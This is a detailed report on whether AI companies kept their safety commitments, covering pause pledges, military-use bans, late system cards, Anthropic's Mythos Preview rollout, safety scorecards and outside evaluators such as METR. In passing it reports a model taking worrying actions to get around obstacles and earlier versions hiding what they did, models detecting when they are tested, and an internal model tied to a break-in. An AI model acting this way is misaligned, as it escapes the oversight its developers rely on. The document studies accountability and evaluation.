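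When Google announced the second version, it highlighted the additions, including recommended security levels and a section on models that deceive their developers. The new version also changed the hold from a stated response to a possible one, which readers could see only by comparing the texts. Google's internal councils review the response plans. A third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered and extended some safeguards to models that Google uses only internally, so Google's later revisions did not all weaken its commitments.

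At the time, Meta's promise to stop development was the plainest of the four companies', but the condition for stopping was very hard to meet because a model had to make the attack possible by itself. If a model only gave attackers significant help, Meta would withhold it from release but could keep developing it. The comparison with existing tools also works as an unstated competitor clause, since each dangerous model that someone else releases reduces what Meta's model would add. Meta's own leaders would make the decision.

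In 2026 Meta replaced this document with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control over a model. Whether the new text is better overall is disputable. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth in its mid-2026 index, but its reviewers accused Meta and other companies of "moving the goalposts" on pauses, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In December 2025, METR had counted both Google and Meta as having conditions for halting development, but its count does not distinguish mandatory halts from optional ones.

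### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Promises about resources should be easier to check than promises about danger, because they specify an amount. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The team lasted less than one year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

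Five senators asked OpenAI that July whether it would honour the pledge. Altman replied in a public post soon afterwards that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, "as we said last july". But the original pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, all for one research problem. As an illustration with invented numbers, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 three years later, the original pledge would amount to 20 units and Altman's version to 200, which could go to anything the company calls safety. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 could count towards Altman's version but hardly towards the original.

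Altman's version may therefore be more generous, but it is much harder to hold the company to. The four years run until July 2027, so strictly the original pledge has not yet fallen due, though it is too late for the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. OpenAI has not published accounts of its computing power that would let outsiders check either version, but reporting from inside the company suggests that the pledge was broken.

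### Bans on military use

OpenAI, Google and Meta each removed or narrowed their rules against military uses of their AI between January 2024 and February 2025. Unlike safety frameworks, these rules do not depend on a test or threshold, so readers could at least see when the wording changed.

**OpenAI** removed a ban on using its models for "military and warfare" when it rewrote its usage policies in January 2024. The company said the rewrite made the rules clearer. After the news site *The Intercept* noticed the removal, OpenAI said it still prohibited using its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that a blanket ban would have ruled out national security work it wanted to support, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency on securing software. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told *The Intercept* that biased and inaccurate language models would make military operations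 less precise and put civilians at risk. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, which covered prototypes for warfighting and administration.

**Meta** was the most open about its change. The licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 Meta announced an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, which it extended to close allies. It argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if they built on American open models. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had used a Llama model without permission. Meta has little control over who runs its models because it publishes their weights. In October, the AI Now Institute, a research group, had warned that military systems built on commercial models could expose personal data and give adversaries new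 ways to attack.

**Google** made the oldest pledge. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025, the day it published the second version of its safety framework. In a post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not mention that Google had dropped its list of forbidden uses, but journalists reported it that day. Human Rights Watch responded that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

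The argument about democracies has some force, since a government that people can vote out may be a better customer for this technology than one they cannot. But the same argument applied in 2018, when Google promised not to build weapons. The market and the politics had changed by 2025, and Google's post did not explain why the company could not support democratic governments while still refusing to build weapons.

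## Promises that fall due when a model is released

Some promises fall due with every important model, whereas a company can go for years without having to decide whether to keep a promise to pause. Companies have said they will test a model before release, publish a system card, and explain governments' part in the testing. Anthropic has also promised to publish an updated discussion of risk when a new model is much more capable than its predecessors. Each release lets outsiders check again whether a company does what it said, which is the closest thing in AI to a repeated measurement of compliance.

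The known cases do not give a failure rate, because reporters and campaigners write about missing system cards and rarely about punctual ones. The due date is partly a convention. The White House commitments call for a report on each major release within their scope, and the Seoul commitments call for openness about how a company assesses risk, but neither sets release day as the deadline. Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that leading developers typically publish a report alongside a frontier model. People also need the information when they start using the model. Release day is therefore a reasonable due date, though a company can dispute it.

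### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". After that claim, Google could hardly argue that the model was too weak for its promises to apply. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged it almost certainly within the scope of the White House commitments. They added that Google had made similar promises in Seoul and under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023. Google's disclosures came in stages:

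- **25 March:** Google releases the model, labelled "experimental", without a safety report.
- **2 April:** It tells *Fortune* that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, tells TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is experimental.
- **16 April:** Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after release, with a brief section on safety tests.
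- **28 April:** It adds a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, and mentions outside testers without naming them.
- **Late August:** It names four of the testers, including the UK AI Security Institute.

Doshi said an experimental rollout releases a model in a limited way to collect feedback, and that the model card follows when the product is ready. But TIME reported that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

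The document of 28 April concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous advances in areas including hacking. By then, the public had been using the model for 34 days. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had called the earlier card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

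On 29 August, sixty members from both houses of the British Parliament accused Google of a "breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name every outside tester and give the exact testing dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

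PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, makes a narrower case than its title suggests. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. This limited charge is fair, because Google says it did assess them and the promise does not mention publication. The paper's stronger charge concerns the promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in risk assessment. Google did not answer when *Fortune* asked about this in April, and gave the explanation only five months after release.

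Google eventually published both the test results and the names, so "partly kept" is the right rating. If it had finished its tests before release, as it said, the work left was mostly writing them up, and anyone could see that the card was missing. Google must have expected to lose very little by being late, and the response, a critical letter five months later, suggests that it was right.

A month earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had similarly released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days before publishing its system card. OpenAI, too, said it had tested the system rigorously before release. TIME contrasts this delay with GPT-5, which had a safety report on the day it came out.

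### Access for government testers

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their models. Later in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each let the British and American institutes test a model before its release.

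Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini, according to Nolan and Kahn, but it told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March. Its public statement gave a different impression, saying that Google's models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". A company can still use testing after release to find and fix faults, but such testing cannot influence the decision to release.

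The Seoul text requires less of companies than the Bletchley announcement did. Companies must consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain what role governments play, so a company that gave governments no access could comply by saying so. Google's late explanation therefore counts against it under the Seoul text, but its late sharing of the model does so only under the 2023 Bletchley agreement.

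Anthropic was quicker to explain the role of governments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports that outside groups "including government organizations" tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the company used their results in its risk assessment. The card's summary of this testing gives no dates, so it is unclear from the summary whether the government testers had the model before Anthropic's partners, some of whom had been using it for weeks before the announcement.

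### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for the model. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Nolan cites this decision and Google's delay as examples of companies pulling back on disclosure.

OpenAI's answer has some support in the texts. The Seoul commitments exclude models that trail the most advanced ones. The White House commitments do too if the "current" frontier means the frontier on the day of release, but if it means the frontier of July 2023, OpenAI very probably owed a report. The dispute is entirely about scope, since OpenAI openly said it would not publish one. Under the narrower reading, a company could release a series of strong second-best models, which millions of people might use, without ever publishing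 a safety report.

xAI could not easily have made the same argument about Grok 4, its most advanced model, which it launched in July 2025 without a system card. The company had never signed the White House commitments, but it had promised in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and risks. By 17 July it had published no safety results, and it did not respond when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would come out.

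Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but outsiders had no way to answer his questions.

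People using Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said that it had investigated and changed the model's instructions. A system card might not have mentioned this behaviour, but it would at least have shown what xAI had looked for. xAI broke its promise of openness at launch, but the public evidence from that time doesn't show whether it also failed to test the model properly.

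### The lapses Anthropic reported in 2024

Outsiders noticed all of these failures because a document was missing. But they would have had little chance of noticing the lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Lapse | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | The extra time allowed better testing | Extended the limit to six months |
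| It replaced the policy's sample tasks for testing whether a model can act alone, without updating the policy | The new tests were better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed an update | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | Began to track such gaps systematically |
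| Tests in one area were not explicitly designed to give warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute | No available method could predict that margin with confidence | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but the missing elicitation techniques are more serious because they affect what the tests can detect. One of them, "best-of-N", gives a model several tries at a task and counts the best one. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of its tries, a single-try test will usually record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone trying to misuse the model could also try ten times, so the single-try test would make the model look safer than it is.

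Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a list that nobody outside the company could have compiled. Publishing it did the company little harm, because the list came out with version 2.0 of the policy, which relaxed some of the rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. Anthropic responded to three of the four cases by changing the policy's text, and promised to change how it worked only for the elicitation gap. It concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

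### When partners received Claude Mythos Preview

Eighteen months later, readers of Anthropic's documents argued that the company had missed another deadline, this time under version 3.0 of the policy. Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains two duties that can fall due between Risk Reports:

- When Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis.
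- It must publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

The policy took effect on 24 February 2026. That same day, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. On 7 April it announced the model and published a system card and a separate discussion of the risk that the model might act against its developers' wishes. But *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, says that many partners had "already been using" the model "for several weeks". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic had extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

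Whether the discussion was late depends on what "publicly deploy" means, and the policy does not define it. In ordinary English, a model that the public cannot use has not been publicly deployed. Anthropic had decided against general access because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and restricted partners to cybersecurity work. The British parliamentarians' proposed definition of deployment, written to stop companies from avoiding their commitments by calling a model "experimental", would also have excluded Mythos Preview. On this reading, the first duty did not require the discussion that Anthropic published.

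Critics argue that any use outside the company counts as public deployment. Section 3.1 supports this reading because it mentions only public and internal deployment, so a model shared with dozens of companies would otherwise be covered by neither. Anthropic also seemed to accept that the duty applied. Under the heading "RSP decision-making", the system card cites the clause on significantly more capable models, says that Mythos Preview is such a model, and discusses the model's effect on the risk assessment. If the duty applied on 7 April because partners had access, it is hard to see why it did not apply when the launch partners first got the model.

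The card's wording does not settle whether the discussion was due. It describes a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote reads "the model has not been released". Anthropic may have drafted some of the text when it still expected a general release. It may also have followed the clause voluntarily, in which case citing the clause would not be an admission that the discussion was due.

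The 30-day duty is even harder to apply, because the 30 days start only when the company determines that a model poses significant additional risks. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after internal use began. That was 12 days late if it made the determination on the first day, but on time if it did so on 8 March or later. The policy sets no deadline for the determination, so a company could keep putting it off and the 30 days would never start.

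It is also unclear whether the model met the condition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the separate discussion, concludes that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". A risk can be higher than before without being significant. The policy also automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Staff used Mythos Preview heavily as an autonomous agent, but the published description does not establish that they used it for such research.

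An earlier discussion would have been of some use to the partners, who would have learned that the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles and that previous versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. They still would not have known how much danger the model posed in their own systems, because Anthropic left risks from external use out of the analysis on the grounds that the model was not generally available.

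Anthropic has since reworded both duties without resolving the dispute. Version 3.3, in May, "refines" the approach to such updates, and its changelog entry does not mention Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to compare a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, not only those in the latest Risk Report. It still does not define "publicly deploy" or say how soon Anthropic must assess an internal model.

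Access that is neither internal nor public has become more common. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 that already had access. In October, the company opened a three-tier access programme for vetted security professionals, which covers its most capable models and loosens some of their filters. The same question will arise if Anthropic gives such users a much stronger model before anyone else.

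### Late documents and missing safeguards

| Verdict | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partly kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro: system card | First card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 |
| Partly kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro: role of governments | Google explained it after five months |
| Partly kept | Deep Research: system card | OpenAI published it after 22 days |
| Partly kept | British access before release, promised in 2023 | Some developers gave it for some models; Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release |
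| Partly kept | Anthropic's tests, 2023–24 | Anthropic ran them, with four lapses |
| Broken at launch | Grok 4: safety results | xAI had published none by 17 July 2025 |
| Cannot be checked from outside | Grok 4: quality of testing | An adviser said xAI had run tests, but gave no results |
| Cannot be checked from outside | Mythos Preview: internal use | Nobody outside knows when, or whether, Anthropic made the determination that starts the 30 days |
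| Depends on the wording | GPT-4.1: safety report | Broken if the "current" frontier is that of 2023; otherwise probably not due |
| Depends on the wording | Mythos Preview: use by partners | Several weeks late if partners count as public; otherwise not due |

When a company releases a model without a safety report, outsiders may not be able to tell whether only the report is late or safeguards are missing too. If the company tested the model, understood the results and put the necessary protections in place before release, the late report prevents others from checking that work but does not make the model more dangerous. If it skipped the tests or ran weak ones, people may be using a model whose dangers nobody has measured, and publishing a report on time would not protect them.

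By this standard, Google's late model card was probably a documentation failure, if the company's account of its testing before release is accurate. Its late sharing of the model with the British institute was closer to a missing safeguard, because an independent check that might have delayed the release came too late. Anthropic's three-day overrun was minor. But its weak elicitation was a flaw in the safeguard itself, even though the company formally met the requirement to run tests.

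Anthropic's record with Mythos Preview is mixed. It reviewed the model before staff used it widely, and it restricted what partners could do with it. But it also reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It judged that these errors posed no significant danger at this level of ability, but that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. According to the system card, Anthropic discovered some oversights late in its evaluation, which had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. If a stronger model were used for a few weeks before its evaluation was complete, the consequences could be serious.

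The exact testing dates that the parliamentarians requested would help outsiders tell whether a company only published its test results late or released the model before it had them. If a card comes out 22 days after release, for example, the tests might have finished a week before release or 20 days after it.

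## Who checks the companies

Exact testing dates would show whether a company finished its tests before a release, but someone has to examine the work to judge whether the tests were good and whether the company reported the results fairly. Company staff do some of this checking, as do outsiders who grade public documents, reviewers a company invites to read one of its reports, and evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months.

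| Check | What the checkers see | Who pays | Who may publish | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports and reviews | Potentially everything | The company | The company | Whatever managers or the board decide |
| Scorecards | Public documents, and sometimes survey answers | The scorers or their funders | The scorers, freely | A low grade and some press coverage |
| Invited review of a report | The report and some private material | METR's donors, in the main example | METR, though Anthropic had a veto in early 2026 | A public disagreement, and perhaps a corrected report |
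| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, data and staff, within agreed limits | Often the evaluators' donors; the company supplies computing power | The evaluators, after redactions | A public finding; at OpenAI, a board committee also gets at least one full report |

None of these is a regular compliance audit, in which someone outside the company checks whether it did what it promised. Anthropic once promised something close to one.

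### Anthropic's internal checks and its promised audit

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it described three checks on its compliance. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The officer would regularly tell the board about substantial breaches and overall trends. About once a year, Anthropic would commission an outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.

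The outside review would have been a narrow compliance audit. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on time and sent the results to the right people, without judging whether the tests were any good. Even so, a reviewer with access to internal records could settle some disputes, such as when the 30-day deadline for Claude Mythos Preview started running.

Under the 2024 timetable, the first review was due by about October 2025. Anthropic does not appear to have published one or named a reviewer. It had promised to commission the review but not to publish it, so the verdict is "cannot be checked from outside". The Future of Life Institute nonetheless credits the company for the promise by listing "commitments for third-party audits" among its strengths.

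A company's staff can find problems that no outsider would. Anthropic itself disclosed that its bioweapon filters were off during 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could have noticed.

But staff who report a breach rely on their own managers to act on it, and many have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, a standard few long-serving employees of an AI start-up would meet.

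Internal checks at other companies have weaknesses too. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. It considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids the signer to criticise the company.

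### Grades from public evidence

Wang and colleagues' audit and the Midas Project's tracker each examined one set of promises. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is much broader. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gave its evidence to seven outside reviewers, who graded the companies in the areas they knew best. It then averaged the grades.

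| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI was 0.05 points short of a D-. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much clearer.

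The evidence behind the grades varies in quality. Anyone can check the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pause pledges, because it concerns published texts. The institute also sent companies 35 questions about practices they do not publish. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It did not try to assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

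Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work like its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe.

The objection is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. But open weights don't explain why Mistral published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey. They also don't show outsiders how Mistral decided a model was safe to release.

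Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully. But this is only one of 37 indicators, so it probably explains little of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

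Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks commit each company to do. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that such low scores may be natural in a young field.

If a company adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors. No company in the study had earned any of the remaining 46%.

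Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, while the institute gave it a B- for the same subject. Both assessments looked at how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. But Stelling and colleagues compared the framework's text with a long list of practices from mature industries, while the institute's reviewers made an overall judgement and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. The reviewers also graded Anthropic after it rewrote its framework in February 2026, whereas Stelling and colleagues' study predates the rewrite. The institute's overall grade also covers lobbying, military work, the treatment of whistleblowers and models' results on safety benchmarks.

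Most broken promises would not show up in either scorecard. Suppose a company adds a rule to its framework giving its safety team two weeks to test every new model. A scorer who reads the framework can give the company credit the same day. If the team then gets only four days, the score stays the same unless someone leaks this or the company admits it.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

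A reviewer who sees private material can test a company's reasoning against the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under version 3.0 of the company's policy. It rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low", meaning the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or quickly produces more dangerous AI.

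Anthropic's case depended on its model Claude Opus 4.6 being unable to do the work of the company's researchers. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer rule out that ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with that survey.

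The survey's key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that it was unlikely, even though a 40% chance of crossing such a threshold is not a very low risk.

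Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had only summaries of these conversations. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when the company follows up only with those who gave a worrying one.

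METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because it had found in its own experiments that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them. It thought Anthropic had set the wrong test, because progress could accelerate dangerously without full automation if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research.

METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report reached the correct conclusion but did not adequately support it. METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. The inadequate support matters because the next model may be dangerous and could still pass the same survey.

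The bad review had no formal consequence. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish its reasoning about risk, but doesn't set a standard of proof that outsiders could say Anthropic had failed to meet.

The review led Anthropic to promise a correction. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review. One assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would make clear that a respondent had not answered. METR dropped one significant and one minor criticism from the second version but kept its main objections to the survey. It had also written two versions of an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026).

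Anthropic gave METR a private supplement to the report and answered questions about it. In return, Anthropic could ask for redactions or veto publication, though it did neither. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to ask for redactions but not veto publication.

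The process was slow for such a fast-moving field. METR published its review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly excluded.

### An outside review of the August report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. By then its Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside review, but The Next Web and Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) both reported that it had not. Mowshowitz urged the trustees to ask for one next time.

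One section did get an outside review, though not until 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Their access to the private version mattered. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than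 two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But the difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of version 3.4's threshold for automated research. If METR's doubts are justified, Anthropic may have been at or near that threshold while telling the public it was below it. Crossing it would not by itself have required the company to delay a model. The review also came 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

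### Why evaluators want to work inside

Some promises cover what a company does long before its model is finished. A researcher can check a DNA supplier's screening by placing a test order, but no outsider has a similar way to check a private training run.

OpenAI says in its account of external testing that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But outside testers often worked on the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder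 to learn how they would otherwise behave.

METR tried an intermediate arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private information METR could use in the public report.

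### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR had asked for this change in the spring. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

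METR's first report from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks there, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and had interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

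Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

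Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how it speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which would add to the danger METR was there to assess. But the public then has to trust METR. METR is funded by donations, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and took no payment from Anthropic for this work. However, it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it depends on AI companies for the access that makes its reports valuable. This gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if nobody involved is dishonest.

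More access does not guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis if a company has removed the evidence for it.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's plan on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations.

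| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
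| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

These are substantial investigations, but they are more limited than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce's staff will see a few models, selected tests and many records from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each person Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the promise.

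According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's claim about the accord plausible, but says the company appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise. For now, the pledge is best described as partly kept. Altman made it less than three months before the first evaluators were due to start, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

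The four organisations also differ in how independent they are of OpenAI. Transluce is a nonprofit and takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

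### What the evaluators may tell the public

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other private information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This restriction is awkward because OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

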